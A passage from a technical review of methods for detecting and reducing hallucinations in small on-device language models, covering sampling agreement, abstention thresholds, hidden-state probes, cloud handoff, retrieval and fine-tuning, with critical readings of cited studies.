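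*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared four detectors on 200 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, using four-bit copies of two 3B models. Three of the detectors used five samples per question. One of these, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the group shares, which is 0 if all five samples agree and 1.6 if they all differ. It was the worst of the four detectors for Llama 3.2 3B, with an AUROC of 0.691, and the best for Qwen2.5 3B, with 0.892.

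Mittal and Mittal have too little data to conclude that the ranking of detectors reverses between models. Llama answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, the confidence intervals overlap, and two unrelated rankings of four detectors would disagree this strongly one time in six. Their simplest detector, which compares the wording of the samples, still needs the five samples, although they recommend it as needing no sampling. It removes only the need for a second model to compare meanings.

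The low accuracy is suspicious. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports 64.2% for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, where Mittal and Mittal got 6%. Compression alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the prompts or the grading may be at fault. Mittal and Mittal found a grading fault in their own second test because its accuracy was implausibly high, and the implausibly low accuracy in their main test is a reason to doubt that result too.

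### When a model repeats the same error

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists several reasons why samples can agree on a wrong answer. The model may have learned a common misconception or a shortcut that fails on the question, or it may favour an option because of its position. Ding drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are not small, on the hard science questions of GPQA. Higher agreement was only weakly associated with higher accuracy. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

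Hard questions also mislead models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each of 198 GPQA questions from hosted versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Majority voting raised Qwen's accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama.

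Both results can hold because voting favors the answer a model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over 64 samples is right less than 10% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy slightly on many questions and raises it a great deal on a few.

The results on the questions with the highest agreement are more worrying for an app that declines to answer when samples disagree, because it would answer these questions. Qwen's majority answer was right on 52.5% of them and Llama's on 28.6%. Llama was right less often on these questions than on those where its samples agreed least, and Bahuguna found no explanation for this.

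The probability of the final answer letter didn't help to choose between samples either. Each Qwen sample included reasoning before the answer, and even in samples that contradicted the majority, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times as probable as the next option, presumably because the reasoning had already determined it. Across different questions, the letter's probability was slightly informative about which answers were right.

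In multiple-choice tests, an app can shuffle the options between samples so that a model's preference for position A shows up as disagreement among its answers, but there is no equally simple way to detect a misconception.

### When an answer is worth showing

Whether 82.8% is good enough depends on what a wrong answer costs. Let a right answer be worth 1 point, a wrong one cost c points and declining be worth 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, showing it is worth p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is positive when

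p > c/(1 + c).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good (c = 1), the app should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The required probability of being right rises to 90% at c = 9 and 99% at c = 99. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) proposes a scoring rule that follows the same logic.

Applied to the 103 questions, the rule gives these totals.

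| Cost of a wrong answer | Always answer | Decline on disagreement | Always decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | 19 | 0 |
| 3 | −133 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | −487 | −21 | 0 |

Drawing five samples makes the Apple model far less harmful at every penalty for errors, and the method breaks even when an error is 4.8 times as bad as a right answer is good. A user for whom an error is nine times as bad would still do better with no answers at all. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the average benefit, on a rescaled point system, as coverage × (selective accuracy − bar). When selective accuracy is below the bar, the second factor is negative, so answering more questions at that accuracy increases the loss.

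The 90% bar applies to each answer separately, so a set of answers that averages 82.8% can include a group that meets it. Requiring all five samples to agree might isolate such a group, but would lower coverage further. With five samples, there are only a few levels of agreement to choose from.

Declining isn't always worth 0, either. If it is worth a points, the bar becomes (a + c)/(1 + c). Declining may do harm when a medic has no other source of information. With a = −1 and c = 9, the bar falls to 80%, which the five-sample system just passes. If the medic carries a printed dose table, declining only adds the seconds it takes to check the table.

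*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer and letting it decide whether to answer doesn't work well, even in tests that included frontier models. The models' stated confidence stayed almost the same as the penalty rose, as it should, but they did not decline often enough at high penalties. Decisions based on their stated confidence would have been better. A fixed rule in the app's own code avoids this problem, provided that the signal it reads is reliable.

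### Checks that need fewer samples

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) describes software that asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" as an option the second time. If the answer changes at all, the software declines to answer. The paper reports tests of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the smallest being Granite 3.3 2B, on 100 questions from each of four datasets.

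On average, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 40% to 20%, while the share answered correctly fell from about 60% to 50%. That is a good trade for one extra query, but at the average selective accuracy of 68.4%, answering is worthwhile only if an error loses no more than about twice what a right answer gains. The models seldom chose "I don't know". When they changed their answer, they usually switched to a different option, so the method mainly detects unstable answers. Inserting the new option at a random position may cause some of that instability by moving the others.

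A second query can also serve as a self-check similar to P(True). *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares this self-check with the average token probability of the answer. On ARC-Challenge's school science questions, the self-check reduced the error rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 46.2% to 32.1% when the model answered only the half of the questions it scored highest.

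The same paper reports what share of questions each model could answer with at most 10% errors, the standard required by c = 9. With the self-check, the 1.5B model could answer 9.6% of the questions and the 7B version 46.3%. With token probability, each could answer fewer than 1%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the 1.5B model never managed to answer a useful share of questions at a low error rate, and the self-check made TinyLlama 1.1B's ranking of its answers worse. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to judge it correct when checking its own answer.

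Token probabilities might be more useful if software didn't simply average them, because an average can hide one doubtful token, such as a year. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average entropy of an answer's tokens with the highest:

score = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)).

F(x) is the share of tokens in known-correct answers whose entropy is x or less. If the highest-entropy token in an answer has higher entropy than 99% of those tokens, F(maximum) is 0.99, which raises the score and indicates a possible error. The score requires only one answer, yet across eight datasets and ten models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Villani and colleagues could not statistically distinguish its performance from that of methods that need several samples. This result is for all ten models together,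 and the other nine are larger than two billion parameters or of undisclosed size.

To estimate F, the developer needs labelled answers. Villani and colleagues also describe a version without labels that treats all the answers as correct, which works if errors are rare. A sub-2B model that gets most factual questions wrong would be far from meeting that condition.

### Detectors that read internal states

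The simplest detector that learns from a model's hidden states is a linear probe. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) defines it as

probability of an error = σ(w · u),

where u is the hidden state at one chosen layer and token, σ is again the logistic function, and w is a list of weights of the same length as u, which a developer fits to answers labelled right or wrong. For a model whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers, the probe has 2,048 weights, which take almost no memory or time.

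The probe can run before or after the model answers. A probe that works beforehand would let a phone decline the question, or send it to a larger model, without first taking several seconds to generate an answer it will discard.

Detectors more elaborate than a linear classifier seem to gain little. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found in three models of about 7 billion parameters that right and wrong answers differ mainly by a shift of the hidden states in one direction. A linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve alternatives. They used matched pairs of examples, which probably makes the task easier than judging a phone assistant's unpaired answers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that in quantised models a small neural network was never more than 0.01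 better than a linear probe, over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports lower scores. The table shows the AUROC of several detectors on Llama 3.2 3B's answers.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 64.2% | 48.3% | 22.0% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.690 |
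| Semantic entropy | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| First probe | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.626 |
| Second probe | 0.813 | 0.669 | 0.642 |

Sampling was by far the best signal on general knowledge questions, but on medical questions it did no better than the probability of a single answer. The paper's results for Qwen3 4B show the same pattern, with the score for semantic entropy falling from 0.844 on general knowledge to 0.648 on medical questions. The detectors were weakest where the model was wrong most often and where an error could do the most harm. A developer who tested a detector on trivia would overestimate how well it works in a health app.

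### Thresholds with a guarantee

Each of these methods needs a threshold, and a threshold that worked on past questions may let through more errors later. Statistical calibration limits this risk, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one procedure.

1. The developer collects questions with known answers, records the model's uncertainty on each, and sets a limit on the error rate, such as 10%.
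2. For each possible threshold, the software computes the share of errors among the answers that would pass.
3. It adds a margin for chance, which is larger when few answers pass, to get an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. It picks the most permissive threshold whose upper bound is within the limit.

In the Apple test, 5 of the 29 answers shown (17%) were wrong, but a sample this small establishes only that the true error rate is below about 33%, with 95% confidence. All 29 answers would have to be right to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 10%.

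Conformal prediction is a related method that returns a set of answers. The software records the probability the model gave the right option on each calibration question, then finds a cutoff that, say, 90% of the right options clear, with a small correction for the number of questions. For a new question, it keeps every option above the cutoff, and the resulting set contains the right one at least 90% of the time. An app could show an answer when the set has one member and decline to answer when it has several. Conformal risk control extends the idea beyond answer sets to other measures of loss, including the loss from passing a question to the wrong model.

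These guarantees make no assumption about how good the model is, but they do assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the later ones could be swapped without changing the statistics. Calibrating on typed English exam questions and then releasing the app to people who dictate half-sentences in Hindi breaks that assumption. The guarantee also stops applying if an update changes the model file. Younesi notes that steps within one task pose a further difficulty because each step depends on the ones before it.

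Even when the assumption holds, the method guarantees only an average error rate. An app with 10% errors overall might have 3% on cooking questions and 40% on drug doses, so the developer would have to calibrate on dose questions separately. The method also can't improve a poor confidence signal. In Shen's tests, the stated confidence of sub-2B models ranked answers no better than chance. With such a signal, the method would meet a strict error limit by declining nearly every question.

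### How handoff works

Whether a handoff is worthwhile depends on both models. Suppose that the local model's answer has probability p of being right, the larger model's has probability q, and a handoff costs h points in delay, money and lost privacy. With the point system above, handing over beats answering locally when

(q − p) × (1 + c) > h.

At p = 60%, q = 90% and c = 9, a handoff is worth 3 points before subtracting its cost. If both models have a 60% chance of being right, it is worth nothing, however unsure the small model was. Most systems of this kind rely on an assumption stated in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), that low confidence marks errors the larger model can correct.

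Developers rarely know q for a given question, so they usually set the threshold to fit a budget for calls to the larger model. They run the small model on questions with known answers, sort the questions by its confidence, and choose the threshold that hands off the share the budget allows. If the small model is less confident on real questions than on those used for tuning, the device will exceed the budget.

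*Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) describes a system that can pass questions from a model on the device to a cloud model and finally to human experts. Two tests on the device check whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is confident in its answer. If it fails the knowledge test, the question goes to the cloud model, whose answer is accepted only if it passes both tests too.

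### A handoff trial with a 1.5B local model

Younesi used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the local model, apparently at 16 bits given its memory use of about 3 GB, and a 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B in place of a cloud model. The tasks were tool calls, and the software decided at every step how to handle the proposed call. A small classifier estimated the probability that the call would fail, based on token probabilities, the structure of the call, agreement between samples and how serious a mistake would be. Calls with a low estimate ran locally, those in the middle got extra samples or one retry, and those with a high estimate went to the 7B model. Younesi set the thresholds on separate tasks, aiming to hand over 30% of calls.

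| Method | Single calls right | Handed over | Multi-step tasks completed | Steps handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model only | 67.3% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Random handoff | 75.4% | 33.8% | 60% | 30% |
| One decision per task | 73.1% | 42.3% | 57% | 30% |
| Agreement between samples | 82.7% | 38.5% | 66% | 38% |
| Classifier at each step | 82.7% | 30.8% | 69% | 30% |
| 7B model only | 92.3% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

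The classifier kept about 70% of the steps on the device and closed roughly 60% of the gap to the 7B model. It also reduced wrong calls with outside consequences, such as sending an email, from 8 in 52 to 2 in 52.

Much of the classifier's gain came from using a better model some of the time. On multi-step tasks, handing questions over at random added 12 points, and letting the classifier choose them added 21. The 9-point difference has a 95% interval from −0.6 to 18.8, so this trial of 100 tasks doesn't establish that the classifier chose better than chance, as Younesi acknowledges. The 21-point gain over the 1.5B model alone is statistically significant, with an interval from 11 to 31 points.

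Token probabilities alone predicted failure poorly, with an AUROC of 0.565 compared with 0.829 for all signals combined. The benefit also depended on the size of the local model. Qwen2.5-3B got 88.5% of single calls right without help, which left little for the 7B model to correct.

The classifier cut the text sent to the larger model from 475 to 135 tokens per task. Younesi gives a latency of 0.78 seconds, compared with 2.26 for the 7B model alone. The 0.78 figure is probably a median, because the local model took 0.7 seconds and the 7B model added 1.5 on nearly a third of the tasks, which makes the mean about 1.2. A median would describe a request that stayed on the device. A user whose request was handed over would have waited more than two seconds, plus any delay from a mobile network.

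The trial didn't include a lost connection, but its effect can be estimated from the results. In 55 of the 100 multi-step tasks, a mixture of local and remote steps succeeded, so at most 14 of the 69 completed tasks needed no help. (One passage gives 55% as a share of the completed tasks, which would raise the 14 to 31.) If an offline device stopped at every step it would normally hand over, it would therefore complete fewer tasks than the 48 that the 1.5B model completed alone. Running those steps locally would bring the total back to 48, but also bring back all the errors that the handoffs had prevented. Stopping is the better choice for consequential actions, but the user will notice how little the assistant can do offline.

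### A commercial version

Cactus, which makes software for running models on devices, sells handoff as a product. It attaches a probe of about 65,000 parameters to Gemma 4 E2B, which has 5.1 billion parameters in total. The probe uses the model's hidden states to produce a confidence score for each answer, and the app sends the question to a cloud model if the score falls below a threshold. The results below are Cactus's own measurements and have not been independently replicated.

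According to Cactus's documentation, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.814 over 12 text, image and sound benchmarks that it had not seen in training, compared with 0.549 for token entropy. At 16-bit precision, the system matched the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on most benchmarks by handing 15% to 35% of the questions to a cloud model. Cactus identifies that model as Flash-Lite itself on its product page, but as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in its documentation. A stronger cloud model would correct more errors per handoff, so the percentages mean little unless we know which model was used.

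With compression to 4 bits, the system needed to hand off a larger share of questions, by 5 to 10 percentage points on most benchmarks. On the MMLU-Pro exam, the share rose from about half to about 90%. The local model's accuracy there fell to 28%, and the probe's AUROC fell towards 0.5. This is a poor sign for sub-2B models, which often score that low on hard exams without compression.

On offline use, Cactus says only that cloud routing resumes when the connection returns and that developers can force a local-only mode. Until then, the user presumably gets the local answer, even to a question that the probe would have sent to the cloud. The software returns the score along with the text, but the app's developer has to write any rule for withholding the answer or attaching a warning.

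## Mitigation trials: retrieval, task-specific training and answer checking

A developer who wants better answers offline can put the missing facts in the prompt, train the model further, or use a second model on the device to check the answers against a source. Resampling and declining to answer don't add knowledge to a small model, and a handoff usually needs a connection.

### How retrieval works on a device

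Retrieval lets a model answer from stored text instead of from memory.

1. Before release, the developer cuts the documents into passages, often of about 100 words, and builds an index.
2. When a user asks something, software looks for the passages that match best. Keyword search scores passages by the words they share with the question. Embedding search uses a small extra model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.
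3. The app adds the best passages to the prompt, and the model generates an answer.

Pandey (2026) timed keyword and embedding search over 500,000 Wikipedia passages on a cloud server in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, a separate study from the audit of Apple's model. Keyword search took 3.5 milliseconds and embedding search about 230. With 1,024 numbers per passage at 32 bits each, the embeddings alone would take up 2 GB, more than twice as much as a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters. Embeddings for a first-aid manual of 1,000 passages would take up only 4 MB.

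Retrieval can fail because the search doesn't find the right passage, or because the model is given the passage but doesn't use it or uses it incorrectly. Better search fixes only the first problem. An experiment has to give the model the right passage directly to tell the two apart.

### The correct passage, search results or nothing

Pandey tested retrieval with SmolLM2 360M and three Qwen2.5 chat models, all at 4 bits, on 756 questions whose answers appear in the Wikipedia passages. Each model answered with no passage, with the results of embedding search, and with a passage containing the answer at the top of the list. The table shows how many questions each model got right. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and they reproduce the paper's total of 2,588 failures with the correct passage.

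| Model | No passage | Search results | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 86 | 62 | 104 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 125 | 97 | 149 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 166 | 128 | 183 |

The totals combine large gains and large losses. With the correct passage, the 1.5B model answered 67 questions it couldn't answer from memory, but missed 49 of the 86 it had answered correctly from memory. With search results, it gained 31 and lost 55. Most of those results were distractions, since the top five contained the answer for only about 16% of the 1,000 questions in the full set.

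Pandey concludes that retrieval does more harm than good at this scale. This holds for the search results, but all three Qwen models did slightly better with the correct passage than with none. Pandey also concludes that the main obstacle is the models' use of the text rather than the search. Search quality matters more than this suggests, because replacing the search results with the correct passage gave the 1.5B model 42 more right answers.

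The losses are probably smaller than they look. The scoring accepted only the exact answer, so "between 1887 and 1889" counted as wrong for a question about the Eiffel Tower. A model that gives wordier answers when it has a passage would lose points without making more errors. Accuracy on the questions a model "knew" also started at 100% by definition, because these were the ones it had just answered correctly. Any change to the prompt would have lowered that figure, as the rewording experiments showed, and a control with a reworded prompt and no passage would have measured by how much. Some "correct" passages may also have been incomplete, because they only had to contain the text of the answer. Half of the original questions came from HotpotQA, where the answer typically depends on facts from two articles.

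Even so, the 1.5B model answered only 14% of the questions correctly when given a passage containing the answer. An automatic classification of its failures found that 64% had no meaningful overlap with the passage and 20% were refusals. The model therefore gave wrong answers to at most about 69% of all the questions. Its hallucination rate, which excludes the questions it got right, was at most 80%. Pandey classified errors only in that condition, so the study doesn't show whether retrieval made false statements more or less common.

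Telling a model to use the passages only if they helped made little difference. In a pilot with 200 questions, the 3B model scored 12.5% with that instruction, 12.0% when told to answer from the passages, and 19.5% with no passages.

### Where retrieval does help

*Pocket RAG* (2026) reports much better results on multiple-choice questions about first aid. Llama 3 1B scored 31% on physical first aid without retrieval and 62.5% with retrieval and reranking, which reorders the retrieved passages. With the same set-up, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B both scored 90%. A different embedding model raised Qwen's score to 94.5%.

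These results don't contradict Pandey's, because the task is easier in several ways. A first-aid collection covers a narrow subject, so it is more likely to contain a relevant passage and the system is more likely to retrieve it. The model only has to match the passage to one of the options, and it can't lose points for a wordy answer. But someone asking for first-aid help doesn't supply a list of options. In *HandsOnAid*, a 2B model had to write the advice itself, and showing it a similar example made no clear difference.

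Training for retrieval might help with open questions. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, trained to answer from supplied sources and quote them word for word. The developers report that both beat other models below 4 billion parameters on HotpotQA. An app can use ordinary code to confirm, with little computation, that the quoted words appear in the source, but not that they support the answer.

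The instruction that accompanies the passages can matter as much as the passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of its questions correctly from memory, far more than Pandey's models did on their own questions. When the model was told to answer only from the context and given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Declining is safe if the passages are the only trustworthy source, but it means the model refuses whenever the search fails, even on questions it could have answered from memory.

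A wrong passage is harder to handle than an irrelevant one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models without extra training. It replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and placed that passage among four that didn't contain the answer. The prompt allowed the models to abstain, but this safeguard failed. An app that retrieves from outdated or user-written documents would face the same problem.

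### Fine-tuning and distillation

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts them. The developer can merge the adjustments into the weights afterwards, so the tuned model needs no more memory or time per token than the original.

*Revealing the Power of Post-Training for Small Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2025) defines distillation as training a compact student model to replicate the behaviour of a larger teacher model. The student can copy the teacher's finished answers or its probabilities, which contain more information. For example, if the teacher gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 8% as the capital of Australia, a student trained on the probabilities learns both that Canberra is the answer and that Sydney is the most likely mistake. In some versions, the student generates the text and the teacher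 supplies probabilities for each token, so the training corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B on 14 Italian medical tasks. Training took about two hours per model on one data-centre processor. The table compares their best model, Qwen3 1.7B, with its untuned version and with Qwen3 32B. The untuned version had four worked examples in the prompt and constrained decoding, while Qwen3 32B had the examples but not the constrained decoding. Scores are accuracy for the exam questions and F1 for the other tasks.

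| Task | Qwen3 1.7B, untuned | Qwen3 1.7B, tuned | Qwen3 32B, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding drugs, diseases and other terms | 20.4 | 62.6 | 49.7 |
| Filling in patient forms | 37.1 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
| Linking tests to their results | 12.4 | 37.9 | 11.5 |
| Marking the parts of an argument | 54.9 | 82.0 | 66.3 |
| Exam questions | 59.2 | 64.0 | 82.8 |
| Average of the five | 36.8 | 63.9 | 54.7 |
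| Average on six unseen datasets | 33.2 | 39.3 | 61.7 |

The tuned model beat one with almost 19 times as many parameters on all four tasks where the answer is in the text. On exam questions, which depend more on stored knowledge, tuning helped little and the model stayed 19 points behind the larger one. The emergency department trial showed the same difference between sorting patients by urgency and recalling diagnoses.

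Part of the tuned model's lead probably comes from learning the annotators' habits. The scoring required an exact match, so a model that includes the word "severe" in a symptom when the annotators left it out gets no credit. A model can't learn many such conventions from four examples, and a 32B model that was also tuned might well have scored higher. The tuned Gemma and Llama models also scored above the 32B model on average, but only the Qwen models' lead was statistically significant at the 95% level.

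On datasets that Ferrazzi and colleagues kept out of training, the tuned Qwen3 1.7B lost its lead and scored 22 points below Qwen3 32B. Tuning still raised its score by 6 points, and that of Llama 3.2 1B by 12. These datasets were also Italian medical texts and exams, so even a hospital whose forms differ slightly could lose much of the benefit and would need to run its own test.

Extra training on medical text before fine-tuning mostly lowered the models' final scores. Training on about 400 million words of textbooks, theses and emergency records lowered Qwen3 1.7B's score from 63.9 to 57.9 and Llama 3.2 1B's from 59.0 to 53.8. Only the chat version of Gemma improved.

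Fine-tuning a small model for one task can make it worse at others. *From Large to Super-Tiny* (2025) reports that distilling a larger model into Qwen2.5 0.5B, or training it on a teacher's selected answers, considerably weakened its performance outside the task when either method was used alone. Adding reinforcement learning after training on selected answers improved performance by a little over one percentage point, both on the task and outside it. The weakening matters for a general assistant but hardly matters for an app that only fills in forms. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) points out that the developer also has to repeat the tuning for every new model.

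### How new facts can damage old ones

Answers written by a teacher model or a human expert often contain facts that the small model never learned. Training on these answers to add knowledge can make the model forget facts it already had.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They sorted questions about places, people and books into those the model always answered correctly and those it never answered correctly. They then trained it on 8,000 questions from each group and tested it on other questions it had always answered correctly before training. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to one of these test questions, which is a narrower definition than usual.

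| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and new facts, self-distillation | about 93% or more | about 91% |

Accuracy on the other known facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points once the model began to learn the new facts. Accuracy did not decline when the model was fine-tuned without new facts, so fine-tuning itself isn't the cause.

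The third row shows a remedy for developers who want to teach a format and not facts. They update only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and freeze the rest. The last row allows both. In self-distillation, the developer briefly trains the model on known facts, saves a copy, and continues training with the loss

loss = error on the training answers + λ × difference from the saved copy's probabilities.

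Here λ sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier probabilities. The model can still learn the new answers, but the training penalizes it for changing others.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model forgot facts because it lacked the capacity to store more. They taught it invented facts about entities with either realistic names or random codes. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting. Interference between similar names can explain this difference, but a shortage of capacity can't. Smith and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for invented references.

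Using invented biographies, Dang, Hu and colleagues (*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, 2025) found similar damage in the same 1.5B model. When all the training questions of one type, such as what a person had studied, were about unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that type fell by more than half for people it knew. Errors also spread to real questions from Wikipedia. A small set of examples did more damage when all the facts of that type were new than when some were familiar. Adding a few known facts towards the end of training repaired much of the harm.

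Another approach is to rewrite the training answers, keeping only claims that the base model can recall consistently. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found that this reduced false statements in Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B and largely preserved their general abilities. Both models are well above two billion parameters, but the method should suit smaller ones, which can recall fewer of the claims in a teacher's answers.

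### Training a model to say "I don't know"

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is by example. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes one such method, R-tuning, in which the developer finds the questions a model gets wrong, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result.

Reinforcement learning instead samples several answers to each question, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one, where λ is now the penalty. This applies the penalty rule from the abstention trials during training, so a well-trained model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

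Separate copies of Qwen3 1.7B, each with a different penalty, were trained on 25,600 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exams. MedQA was not part of the training. The figures in the table are percentages of all questions, except for selective accuracy.

| Penalty | MedMCQA right | MedMCQA wrong | Selective accuracy | MedQA right | MedQA wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
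| 0 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 59.3 | 42.8 | 32.8 | 56.6 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 5.2 | 75.5 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 72.8 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 87.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 85.7 |

This is the best evidence that a sub-2B model can learn to withhold its worse answers. Selective accuracy rose with every increase in the penalty and always exceeded the threshold for that penalty. But the model also withheld many right answers. At a penalty of 2, wrong answers fell by nine tenths and right answers by two thirds. At 5, the hallucination rate on MedMCQA was 1%, but the model answered only 7% of the questions. At 10, it declined practically everything, because no version was ever right 91% of the time.

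The model could have answered many of the questions it declined. The version without a penalty was right 38% of the time on questions that the penalty-1 version usually declined, compared with 50% overall. Training had taught the model to tell harder questions from easier ones, but only modestly well.

Before this training, stating the penalty in the prompt had no useful effect. Raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered the share of questions the model declined from 6.6% to 5.9%.

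Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* that the balance between answering and declining can be sensitive to the rewards used in training. They trained Granite 3.3 2B, at the upper edge of this size range, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable reward for declining.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
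| −0.5 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| 0 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Qwen3 4B did better, still answering 48% of questions correctly and 10% wrongly at a reward of 0.3. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the collapse to total abstention is clear.

On open mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone never taught Granite to decline, because the software can only reward an "I don't know" that the model produces, and Granite almost never produced one. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". The resulting model got 35% of problems right and 26% wrong, which they present as a success. But the version that never declined got 66% right and 34% wrong, so it was also more reliable when it answered (66% compared with 57%). The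 abstaining version is not the best choice at any penalty for wrong answers, because a penalty high enough to favour it over the other version would make declining every problem better still.

### Whether the habit carries over

Mohamadi and colleagues' models still abstained on some questions in MedQA, which are typically ten times as long. That is encouraging, but the subject was still medicine, and the prompt still included an "I don't know" option and the scoring rule. The penalty-1 version also answered 76% of the MedQA questions, compared with 54% on MedMCQA, so a developer couldn't have predicted its coverage from the training set.

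Other work suggests that trained abstention is fragile. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to admit ignorance. When the test prompts omitted the instruction, the model no longer declined any unanswerable questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention training carries over poorly to new subjects, and that ordinary fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to abstain. A developer who trains a model to abstain and later fine-tunes it for a task would have to test abstention again.

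*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested abstention-trained models on a retrieval task that differed from their training. The 3B model declined 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36%, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones, down from about 98%. Its accuracy on those attempts went from 50% to 52%, while a 7B model's fell from 61% to 57%. The training made the models decline more questions of both kinds, but it didn't make them better at telling which ones to decline.

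### A second model as a checker

A checking model takes a source and a claim and predicts whether the source supports the claim. The task doesn't require judging whether the claim is true, so gaps in a small model's factual knowledge matter less here than when it checks its own answer from memory.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a typical procedure.

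1. Software splits the answer into claims that make sense alone. "It opened in 1932 and is 503 metres long" becomes two claims about a named bridge.
2. The checker compares each claim with short, overlapping pieces of the source.
3. It then checks the claim against the whole source, with the earlier result as a guide, in case the evidence is spread out.

Splitting matters because one wrong number in a long answer is easy to miss. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) also splits the response before checking it and combines the results into one score. Other checkers don't split the response. LettuceDetect labels individual tokens as supported or not (*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026), while MiniCheck judges whole claims. Their published scores use different data and measures, so they don't show which is better.

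*HalluGuard* (2025) reports that its checker, which has 4 billion parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on RAGTruth, a set of answers written from retrieved documents. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims. A 7B version of MiniCheck scored the same. On a wider benchmark, the HalluGuard checker averaged 75.7%, close to GPT-4o's 75.9% but only 1.9 points above the untuned Qwen3 4B it was built from.

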